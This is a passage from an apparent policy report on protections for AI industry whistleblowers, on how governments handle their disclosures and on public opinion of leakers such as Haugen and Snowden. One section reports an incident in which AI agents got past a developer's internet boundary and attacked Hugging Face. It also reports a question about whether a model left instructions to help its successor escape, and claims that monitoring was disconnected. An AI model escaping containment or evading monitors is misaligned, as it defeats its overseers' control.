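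Under the federal bill, her job title and the scale of the possible attack wouldn't decide the case, and her manager was a proper person to tell. But the bill protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. When she first spoke to her manager, the company hadn't yet had a chance to respond, so its lawyers could argue that she had reported only the danger. She could answer that leaving out the test was already a failure to respond. Her position would be clearer if she had written again after the release.

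If she had worked in the company's Paris office, the Directive would require French law to protect her, and the company would have to prove that the reorganisation was the real reason for her dismissal. In London, she would argue that the release endangered people's safety, but she might fail to show that harm was likely. An employee in San Francisco can probably send the same concern to the AI Office, but she is very unlikely to get her job back under European employment law.

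### Why none of these laws pays a reward

Under American securities law, insiders who report violations receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in cases where these exceed $1 million. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, put total payments since 2012 at over $2.2 billion to more than 444 people, an average of roughly $5 million. Payments this large may be one reason insiders keep reporting in an industry that regulators already watch closely.

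This scheme would be difficult to copy for AI safety. A danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty, so there is no money to share. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, after legislators cut the figure from $10 million, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000. That is about half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer, and few people would risk their career for it. The New York City Council's bill would also pay whistleblowers out of fines, so it would be worth little to them if the fines were small.

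A percentage reward can also encourage an insider to wait while a breach grows, which is dangerous if the breach could kill people. Gitau and colleagues suggest making the employer pay instead, by letting a wronged insider's equity vest early. They also see this as an incentive to report, though it would compensate only insiders who suffer retaliation.

Some AI insiders can already claim a reward under older laws, through the False Claims Act if a developer lied to a government customer about its safety testing, or through the SEC if it lied to investors.

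### How broad should protection be?

Bullock and Arnold of LawAI argue that legislators can't list every dangerous practice in a field that changes this quickly. Their example is the music-sharing service Napster, founded in 1999. It wasn't clear at first that Napster was illegal, and by the time courts decided it was, other services were using slightly different technology. The Supreme Court didn't settle the legality of that technology until 2005. A law that protects only reports of illegality would leave AI employees unprotected during such delays.

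They also argue that protection puts little burden on companies, since a company can comply by not retaliating, without delaying a product or following a prescribed safety procedure. This may be why some prominent opponents of AI regulation, including the investor Martin Casado, reacted favourably to SB 53. Bullock and Arnold saw little open opposition to the federal bill in mid-2025.

A company that never retaliates can still have to defend a lawsuit from an underperforming employee who complained shortly before being dismissed. Gitau and colleagues want federal law to adopt California's presumption that a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint is retaliation, which would make such lawsuits much more common. Because raising concerns is a safety researcher's job, the presumption would apply to most dismissals of safety researchers, whatever the cause. Employers could rebut the presumption,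 but it would do little to distinguish retaliation from ordinary dismissals in the jobs where these laws matter most.

The federal bill would exclude more false or trivial reports than some summaries suggest. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as acting in good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, so an employer could still discipline someone who sincerely believed something absurd. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms. This keeps out trivial complaints, but it may also exclude warnings like Jacob Coxon's that companies will lose control of future systems, a risk that worries many AI insiders more than anything their employers have already released.

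The federal bill protects secrets by not covering disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues would cover them if official channels had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that reporting elsewhere would be futile. The first condition is the easiest to defend, because someone in authority has already had a chance to act. The third is too broad, since a distrustful employee can nearly always find reasons to think a report would be futile.

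The bill's official channels also put trade secrets at risk. Insiders could go to any member of Congress, and congressional offices have much less practice with trade secrets than the specialised office that the Institute for Law & AI had recommended, which the bill does not create. Insiders face a risk as well, because the bill protects only a "lawful act", and the 2016 immunity for giving trade secrets to officials applies only to suspected violations of law. A company could argue that an employee who sent officials a secret test result about a danger that broke no law had violated trade secret law and so lost the bill's protection. One sentence extending the immunity to every disclosure that the bill protects would settle this.

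The phrase "substantial and specific danger" is less vague than it looks, because courts have already applied it under the law that has protected federal civil servants for decades. When Teresa Chambers, head of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that she had too few officers, federal judges asked how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. She eventually got her job back. Judges could ask the same questions about a new AI model, though they would be harder to answer than for an understaffed road patrol.

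The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" has no such history. Gitau and colleagues want to delete it because an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and claim that the insider had nothing to report. They are right about the risk, but the phrase has a reasonable purpose. If a company has fixed a dangerous fault, a later report to Congress may spread sensitive details without making anyone safer. A better version might protect every warning made inside the company, and protect outside reports only when the company has failed to respond.

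### Eighteen months in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. Bullock and Arnold thought it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen.

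Grassley has since tried to get round the committee twice, with the June 2026 amendment to the defence bill and with a request in late September that the Senate approve the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, reporting on a different bill), and Grassley's bill was still pending in November. Congress had not settled the final defence bill by the end of that month, so the amendment still had a chance.

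If the whistleblower bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump will still be able to veto what they pass, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Sayidali and colleagues also mention a competing text, the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower clauses, but they think Grassley's protections are stronger.

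Grassley's bill would leave state laws alone, but other federal proposals might not. In 2025 Obernolte, who sponsors the House version, led an effort to stop states from regulating AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding funds from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order can't repeal state laws, but a lawsuit or an act of Congress could invalidate them.

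If Congress overrode a state's AI safety rules, it would also weaken the state's whistleblower protection, even without mentioning whistleblowers. For example, if it cancelled SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, a Californian who reported that her company had ignored its framework would no longer be reporting a breach of state law. California's general whistleblower statute would remain in force but cover fewer of her concerns. The same would happen in New York, where the general statute will protect reports of breaches of the RAISE Act, the state's new AI safety law, once the act takes effect in January 2027.

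The most recent federal draft would avoid much of this problem. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with Obernolte. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the revised act would set minimum federal safety standards and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well. Federal standards would also broaden what Grassley's bill covers, because insiders could report a breach of any new federal duty for AI developers without having to prove that anyone was in danger.

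## What do governments do when a disclosure reaches them?

Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing insiders, but few require officials to act on the danger. The EU's directive is an exception because it requires authorities to tell the insider what they have done within three months, or six in justified cases. Elsewhere an official can investigate, hold a hearing, draft a law, forward the disclosure or file it away, and the insider may never learn what happened.

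### How the SEC sorts tips

The SEC has to report to Congress on its whistleblower programme every year, so more is known about it than about most others. A tip goes through four stages:

1. Somebody files the tip online or by post. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous must use a lawyer.
2. Enforcement staff read it. They pass promising tips to investigators, send some to other agencies and take most no further.
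3. If an investigation ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and people who think their information helped have 90 days to claim an award.
4. Staff recommend an award or a refusal, the claimant can object, and the commissioners decide.

The SEC sets each award within the 10% to 30% range described in its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), partly by how much the information mattered and how much the person helped. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026), written by lawyers who want clients, warns that vague suspicions seldom succeed. In the 2025 financial year the SEC paid 48 people and turned down 275 claimants. An insider with a dated document therefore does much better than one who, like Jacob Coxon, warns about an entire industry.

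| Financial year | People paid | Total awards | Enforcement actions | Money the SEC obtained in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million | 456 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million | 348 | $1.1 billion |

The award totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Outten & Golden (2026), and the enforcement figures and the 2026 awards come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The SEC received about 26,000 tips in 2026. Dividing 65 by 26,000 gives one in 400, but that isn't any insider's real chance of an award, because the 2026 awards mostly reward tips from earlier years and a few people file in bulk. In 2024, two people sent more than half of the SEC's tips.

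Short-term totals are misleading too. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year. In April it made a single award of more than $50 million, about a third of the year's total. Because awards lag behind cases, the fall in enforcement matters more than award totals to people deciding whether to come forward now. Even if the SEC collected all of the $1.1 billion and every case had come from a tip, awards from that year's cases could not exceed about $330 million.

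### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager on the Facebook team that dealt with election misinformation, left the company in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Some reported Facebook's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that the company's statements to investors contradicted its research. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from the documents on 13 September. Haugen identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

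| | Before her disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | A $5 billion privacy penalty against Facebook (2019) | The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in July 2024. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended |
| US states | Separate inquiries into Facebook, mostly on competition and privacy | A group of attorneys general opened an investigation of Instagram in November 2021. Thirty-three states sued Meta together in October 2023 |
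| UK | The government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021 | Haugen testified on 25 October 2021. The bill became law on 26 October 2023 |
| EU | The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 | Haugen testified on 8 November 2021. Negotiators agreed the Act in April 2022, and the Commission opened two cases against Meta in 2024 |

Campaigners often credit Frances Haugen with Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, but both were well under way before she went public. She probably strengthened them slightly. The parliamentary committee examining the British draft drew heavily on her evidence in its report. The final European law bans platforms from using profiling to target advertisements at children, but members of the European Parliament had been pressing for limits on targeted advertising before she spoke. She also urged legislators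 to open the platforms' data to outside researchers, and in October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act's rules on researcher access. The Commission's original proposal already included such a rule, so this too would probably have happened without her.

Her influence is clearest in the American states. The attorneys general announced their investigation two months after the Journal's first story, and it concerned the same research on young users. Unlike Haugen, they could demand documents from Meta, and they knew from her disclosures what to ask for. By the time they sued, they had far more than she had taken. They accused Meta of designing its products to keep children online and of misleading the public about the risks, which Meta denies. Someone else might eventually have prompted an investigation, since parents and researchers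 were already worried, but the timing makes her the most likely cause.

Congress achieved little after Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, although Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, ran her Senate hearing and agreed with her. They introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later, but it died after House leaders raised concerns about free speech. The SEC has never announced a case based on her complaints. Her lawyers had to show that the company's research would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and harm to teenagers doesn't necessarily lower a company's share price.

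### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a prominent hacker known as Mudge, ran security at Twitter until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent complaints to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. He said that about half of the staff could get into sensitive live systems, that many servers ran outdated software, and that the Indian government had forced Twitter to put one of its agents on the payroll. Twitter said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. The complaints became public on 23 August, and he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September.

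Zatko had an advantage over most AI insiders because an agency already had the power to check his claims. Twitter had been under an FTC order to run a proper security programme since 2011, so the weaknesses he described could have breached that order. No public penalty followed his complaint. The FTC had made Twitter pay $150 million two months earlier, but that was for using people's phone numbers to target advertisements.

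Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, made the most use of the complaint. A Delaware judge let him add Zatko's allegations to his case, but he gave up in October 2022 and bought the company at the original price. Within two weeks the senior privacy and security staff had resigned, and the FTC began sending Twitter many more demands for information. House Republicans then accused the agency of harassing Musk. By 2023 the dispute was about Musk and the FTC, and few people were still asking whether Zatko had been right.

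Zatko's disclosure led to a hearing and perhaps to some of the FTC's questions. Officials evidently found him credible, because the federal cybersecurity agency hired him in 2023. His effect on Twitter is harder to judge, since the new owner dismissed most of the staff whose access he had complained about.

### OpenAI's insiders in Washington, 2024

OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC about their contracts in July 2024, and the complaint prompted letters within weeks. Four Democratic senators and an independent wrote first. In their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Brian Schatz (2024), they first asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research. They cited the New York Times article in which Kokotajlo and others had spoken out. They also asked the company to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements, according to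 Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI on 1 August. His staff had asked for the company's employment agreements and had not yet received them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI responded by pointing to the changes it had made since May.

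Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing power to safety efforts across the whole company. In 2023 OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it then held to one problem, how to control AI far more capable than people. The new wording could also cover everyday work such as stopping users from misusing ChatGPT. A senator's letter can lead a company to repeat a promise while leaving it free to reinterpret the terms.

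In September 2024, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing with AI insiders, including Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. Saunders testified that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. His testimony was specific, first-hand and under oath, but the subcommittee could not inspect OpenAI's systems, and no agency was responsible for checking a private company's security.

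NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that staff had raised similar concerns with OpenAI's leaders and directors, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Prosecutors say that the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room also used an internal tool to look up executives' travel. OpenAI told NDTV that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working.

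### The Hugging Face breach and the Casar letters

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. New York Times reporters saw the messages, and The Straits Times republished their report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a part of the report in which the two employees said the company added no new safeguards.

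The warning became public on 29 September, more than two months after the attack. In the meantime, members of Congress questioned OpenAI without knowing about the warning.

- **3 August.** Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing (MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026)).
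- **10 August.** Greg Casar and 28 other members sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due on 24 August. One asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reports.
- **31 August.** OpenAI replied, a week late, mostly by pointing to published reports and to the work of outside investigators.
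- **2 September.** Casar called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September.

The September letter, Casar (2026), shows that officials had learned a lot without any insider's help. Citing published reports, it says that agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but testing continued. The letter also lists questions OpenAI had not answered, including some about press reports that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

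The two employees could have helped answer that question, because their emails were about monitoring. Outside investigators could reconstruct what the agents did, but the emails showed that executives had heard a warning and given a commercial reason for carrying on. In a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry, that evidence could determine whether the executives' decision is treated as a mistake or as negligence.

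On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again, with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three dismissed safety researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also noted that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings, and asked the company to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight exists.

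No reply from OpenAI had become public by the start of December. On the day of the letter, the company announced that its new monitors had flagged the July attack more than 30 hours ahead when tested on a replay. This is encouraging, but the engineers built the monitors after the attack and knew what to look for. The number of false alarms on an ordinary day would be a better guide to whether staff will act on the next warning.

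The October letter is the most direct official response so far to disclosures by AI insiders, but it has no legal force. No regulator or prosecutor is known to have penalised an AI developer because of something an insider disclosed. The EU's AI Office could impose fines on developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, but it hasn't announced a case that began with a report made through its tool for insiders.

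### Why responses stall

No federal agency was responsible for receiving the two OpenAI employees' warning. The SEC would have wanted to know how the poor monitoring harmed investors. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examines models with the developers' consent. California's attorney general was probably the best person to tell, but only if the poor monitoring broke OpenAI's published safety framework and therefore violated SB 53. Unlike Erika Cheung, who could report Theranos to an agency with inspectors, the OpenAI employees went to executives and then reporters.

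Officials who receive a disclosure may not be able to use it. Representative Casar demanded the logs of the July attack. METR and Redwood, which specialize in this kind of analysis, had six days of supervised access to some of the material, relied on AI to help them read it, and couldn't rule out mistakes. Casar's staff would have been even less able to analyze the logs reliably. Congress closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

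Party politics makes this worse. The bipartisan request for a briefing came first and attracted little attention. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote with fellow Democrats. On 10 August he and 18 colleagues also asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, for hearings with the heads of the AI companies, saying that Congress had "completely failed" to respond to the threat (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). The Democrats were in the minority and couldn't arrange hearings themselves, so criticising the majority in the request, fairly or not, was unlikely to help.

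An insider can lose control of a disclosure once a political party adopts it. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that when news of OpenAI's dismissals broke, Casar said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers. The three dismissed employees had not yet given their own accounts. They might be glad of the support, but a Republican who first hears about the case from Casar may mistake a question about monitoring for a progressive campaign against the industry. Haugen had a milder version of this problem. Both parties wanted to protect children, but many Republicans thought her ideas about misinformation would lead to censorship.

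### Officials who distrust the warnings

Some officials think warnings about AI are a trick. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was frightening the public into supporting rules that would burden smaller rivals. Trump was blunter a year later, when he used the word "hoax".

Sacks had a fair point about companies, since a large developer can afford compliance staff and a start-up often can't. An official should ask who gains from any rule that a company recommends. The argument is much weaker against insiders. The two OpenAI employees wrote privately to their own bosses to ask for better monitoring, which would have slowed down their employer's product. But insiders' warnings often sound like the ones Anthropic publishes, and an official who dismisses the message as marketing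 may not look closely at who sent it. Insiders can best overcome this with documents, because a dated email about disconnected monitors is useful evidence whatever the official thinks of Anthropic.

### What changes in January 2027

The new Democratic majorities in Congress will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). A letter like Casar's would then carry the threat of a subpoena. Democrats have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, and a new bipartisan AI caucus plans to respond rapidly when systems malfunction.

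Several things could still get in the way. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. Most of the promises that Hendrix and Jackson collected in late November concern Nvidia, whose chief executive lost his job over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent and regained it within a fortnight. When Axios reported that staff thought some unreleased models were too dangerous, Casar had to argue that this was "just as important" as the Nvidia news. If a company defies a subpoena, Congress can vote to hold it in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

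Even so, a subpoena would ease some of the difficulties AI insiders have had with Congress. A company can't use a confidentiality contract to stop an employee from answering one. Committee staff can interview people in private, which would suit Axios's two dozen unnamed sources better than a televised hearing. They can then demand the documents those people describe, as the attorneys general did with Meta. The two employees' emails about monitoring are an obvious place to start, since the committee already knows roughly what is in them and who received them.

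## What does the public think of insiders who disclose?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that the law should protect whistleblowers. Opinion is much more evenly divided when a poll names a particular person, and the answers depend on the wording and on which party the disclosure embarrasses. Members of Congress have voters' views to consider when deciding whether to subpoena an AI company or pass Grassley's bill.

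### Support in principle

Campaigners mostly quote a Marist telephone poll from September 2020 of 1,152 American adults, 723 of them likely voters. Whistleblower Network News' *Marist Survey Results* (2020) gives the wording. Among likely voters, 86% agreed that "there should be stronger legal protections from harm" for federal employees "who report fraud in government programs". Marist then asked how urgently, if at all, Congress should pass "stronger laws that protect employees who report corporate fraud". Of the likely voters, 81% called it a priority, but only a little over a quarter of Americans wanted Congress to act immediately.

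In its third question, Marist asked likely voters whether a candidate's support for such laws would make them more likely to vote for that candidate. Of those polled, 44% said it would and 3% said it would make them less likely. Most of the rest said it would make no difference, and 62% of Republicans gave this answer.

Whistleblower Network News sponsored the Marist poll. One of its contributing editors, Stephen Kohn, is a lawyer for whistleblowers (Whistleblower Network News, *Overwhelming Public Support Among Likely Voters For Increased Whistleblower Protections*). He also founded the National Whistleblower Center, a campaign group that uses the results. There is no reason to doubt Marist's interviewing, but the questions are easy to agree with. Someone who "reports fraud" has presumably found real fraud and told somebody entitled to know. Marist didn't mention the press, confidential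 information, or an employer who disputes the facts.

In 2019, an intelligence official's complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president led to Trump's first impeachment. The National Whistleblower Center's *Marist Poll* (2020) concluded that the fight did not appear to have affected support for whistleblower protection. One poll can't show that, because nobody knows what the same people would have answered a year earlier. According to an opinion article in The Hill, 94% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported protecting federal employees. Both are large majorities, but the 16-point gap is far too wide to be chance.

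The National Whistleblower Center helped draft the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and was still using the 2020 Marist poll to promote the bill in 2026. Smulison's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the center's new survey, which asks members of Congress, rather than the public, where they stand on the bill. The November 2025 survey for Outten & Golden is newer than the Marist poll, but it asked workers whether they would speak up themselves.

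### Edward Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about the agency's collection of phone and internet data. He fled to Hong Kong and then to Russia. His case is relevant because he revealed how a secret technical system worked and pollsters asked about him for years. It is an imperfect comparison to an insider at a technology company, because the secrets belonged to the state and he left the country.

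Several polls asked whether Edward Snowden's NSA leak served or harmed the public interest. *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (Pew Research Center, 2013) reported the first, and *Snowden leaks seen as harming the public interest* (Drake, 2013) and Pew Research Center (2014) give the later results. Quinnipiac University asked whether Snowden was a "whistle-blower" or a "traitor", and YouGov (2014) asked for people's general opinion of him and whether he should be prosecuted.

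| Date | Question | More favourable answer | Less favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Did the leak serve or harm the public interest? | Served, 49% | Harmed, 44% |
| July 2013 | Is he more of a whistle-blower or more of a traitor? | Whistle-blower, 55% | Traitor, 34% |
| Oct–Nov 2013 | Did the leaks serve or harm the public interest? | Served, 34% | Harmed, 55% |
| January 2014 | Did the leaks serve or harm the public interest? | Served, 45% | Harmed, 43% |
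| January 2014 | What is your opinion of him? | Favourable, 43% | Unfavourable, 41% |
| January 2014 | Would you support his prosecution, oppose it, or neither? | Oppose, 31% | Support, 28% |

The share who thought Snowden's leaks served the public fell by 15 points between June and November and then rose by 11. In December a federal judge ruled that the phone programme probably violated the Constitution, and in January President Obama proposed reforms. Both events made Snowden look more like someone who had exposed a real problem, though the polls can't prove that these events changed people's minds.

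Young people consistently viewed Edward Snowden more favorably than older people did. In June 2013, 60% of people under 30 said his leak served the public interest, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Most young Americans say Snowden has served the public interest* (2014) found a similar gap the following January. It found much less difference between generations on the surveillance itself, with 59% of people under 30 and about half of those over 50 disapproving. Older Americans' less favorable view of Snowden seems to reflect objections to the leaking more than approval of the surveillance.

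In a January 2014 YouGov poll, 58% of Americans called the collection of phone records an unnecessary intrusion, but only 43% had a favourable opinion of Snowden. At least 15% therefore objected to the collection without viewing him favourably. An AI insider who proves that a company did something wrong should likewise expect some people to object to the wrongdoing without approving of the person who revealed it.

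### What the wording does

In January 2014, Pew found majority support for prosecuting Snowden in every age group over 30, while YouGov found 28% support among all adults. YouGov let people say they neither supported nor opposed prosecution, and 29% did. About three quarters of that group would have had to favour prosecution when pressed for YouGov to find a majority, so some of the difference probably came from how YouGov introduced Snowden. It described him as someone who leaked information about surveillance of Americans, without saying that the information was classified.

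Quinnipiac's choice of labels probably helped Snowden. A respondent who thought he was reckless, but not in league with a foreign power, would find "traitor" too strong and might settle for "whistle-blower". The Week's *What America thinks of Edward Snowden* asked whether there was an "option C". Rasmussen Reports offered one in a poll about Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. In *Just 12% View Julian Assange as Hero* (2024), 12% of likely voters called him a hero, 31% a villain, and 45% something in between. Assange published secrets that others had leaked, so he wasn't an insider, but the result shows how many people may have to pick a side when a poll offers no middle option.

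Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2208034* (2022) asked 2,000 British adults, nine years after Snowden's leaks, whether he was a patriot or a spy. The introduction to the question favoured the answer "patriot" by saying that the leaks had revealed "numerous illegal global surveillance programs". Even so, only 28% chose "patriot", while 22% chose "spy" and 50% had no opinion.

Comparisons between these polls suggest that it matters whether a question says "whistleblower" or "leaker", but the polls also differed in date, interviewing method and answer choices. None of the pollsters randomly split a sample in half and asked each half about a different label, with everything else the same.

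### Which side the disclosure hurts

At first, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to want Edward Snowden prosecuted (59% of each in June 2013), but opinion was divided within each party. The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden a hero to many young Americans, poll suggests* reports that supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against big government, said by 56% to 39% that the leak served the public interest. Liberals agreed by 57% to 38%.

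Opinion about the surveillance depended much more on who was president. In 2006, under George W. Bush, 77% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said they would feel that the government had violated their privacy if it had their phone records. In 2013, under Obama, 53% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said so in response to a similar question.

By 2019, a partisan gap had opened over Snowden. YouGov's *A plurality (36%) of Americans support the prosecution of Julian Assange* (2019) found that 54% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats favoured prosecuting him. Republican opinion of WikiLeaks changed more, and more quickly. In May 2017, after WikiLeaks had published emails from inside the Democratic Party in 2016, Republicans viewed it favourably by 42% to 31%. Two years later they viewed it unfavourably.

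The Republican response to WikiLeaks suggests that when one party takes up an AI insider's cause, as Casar and his fellow Democrats have taken up the dismissals at OpenAI, much of the public will judge the insider partly by who benefits. The first year after Snowden's disclosures is more encouraging. Before politicians had divided into sides, people with opposite politics could reach the same opinion of him for different reasons.

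### Frances Haugen

The public responded more favorably to Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook. Leger's *Facebook, the Whistleblower Claims and the Outage* (2021) reports a web survey of 1,000 Americans and 1,545 Canadians that began three days after her Senate testimony. It found that 59% of the Americans and 64% of the Canadians believed her claims. According to Statista, 17% of the Americans and one in ten of the Canadians did not.

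Leger asked whether Haugen's claims were true, while most of the questions about Snowden concerned whether he had done right. Few people disputed the authenticity of Snowden's documents, so a poll asking whether his claims were true might well have produced a large majority for him too. Many of Haugen's supporters already agreed with her. In the same survey, 62% of Americans said that Facebook harms people's mental health, about the same share as believed her. Respondents could compare her account with their own experience of Facebook, which they couldn't do with a claim about an unreleased AI model.

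Leger didn't ask whether Haugen should have copied tens of thousands of pages or whether Facebook could fairly have sued her for it. Those questions are closer to the ones that divided people over Snowden.

### Fairness against loyalty

Psychologists have proposed that people feel torn about whistleblowing because it is fair but disloyal. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tests this in five online studies. The studies measured whether people would report wrongdoing themselves, not what they thought of somebody who had. The results are still useful because people who think reporting is disloyal will probably think less of those who do it.

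In the first study, 83 people answered questions about how much they valued fairness and loyalty, then rated how likely they were to report each of seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's willingness to report.

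A correlation can't show that valuing fairness causes people to report, so the researchers next tried to change people's values by having 142 participants write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 in the fairness group and 4.47 in the loyalty group. About two thirds of the fairness group scored above the loyalty group's average. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers repeated the study with 151 people and presented the essay as a separate task to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

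In the third study, 135 people recalled a real occasion when they could have reported someone they knew. Those who reported rated fairness as a stronger reason than loyalty (8.0 against 4.7 out of 10), and those who kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.6 against 4.5). People may remember their reasons in a way that flatters them, so this is the weakest of the five studies.

The last study measured actual behaviour. After writing an essay about either fairness or loyalty among fellow online workers, 157 people saw careless work that they believed another worker had submitted. They could recommend barring that worker from future studies and report a breach of the rules. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to do so (4.36 against 3.72 out of seven). But reporting a stranger's bad typing is very different from reporting one's employer, and it carried no risk.

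The essays made almost no difference when the imagined offender was a stranger, and the most difference when it was a family member. This may explain the contrast between Haugen and Snowden. Most people have no tie to Facebook's managers, so they have little reason to mind Haugen's disloyalty to them. Snowden disclosed his own country's secrets, so many Americans could feel that he had betrayed them personally. Waytz and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Haugen's claims were also easier to believe, which may account for some of the contrast.

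Public opinion of an insider also depends on which group people think the insider owed loyalty to. van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between two loyalties, such as loyalty to their colleagues and to a wider community. Their example is Sophie Zhang, a former data scientist at Facebook. "Patriot" and "traitor" both describe loyalty to a country, so pollsters who offered those words were asking about loyalty without mentioning fairness. A developer that accuses an insider of helping China invites the public to judge the insider's loyalty to the nation instead of to the firm.

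Colleagues are likely to judge an insider who discloses more harshly than the public does. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note in their review of the research that people who took part in questionable conduct often denigrate those who speak against it. A national poll can't measure this, because hardly any of the respondents worked on the product.

Observers judge insiders partly on their motives, which they may also misread. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a later experiment with 150 people from many professions. Concern for others and loyalty were most closely linked to decisions about speaking up, but the participants underestimated both and expected features of the organisation to matter more.

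### Does punishment make an insider believable?

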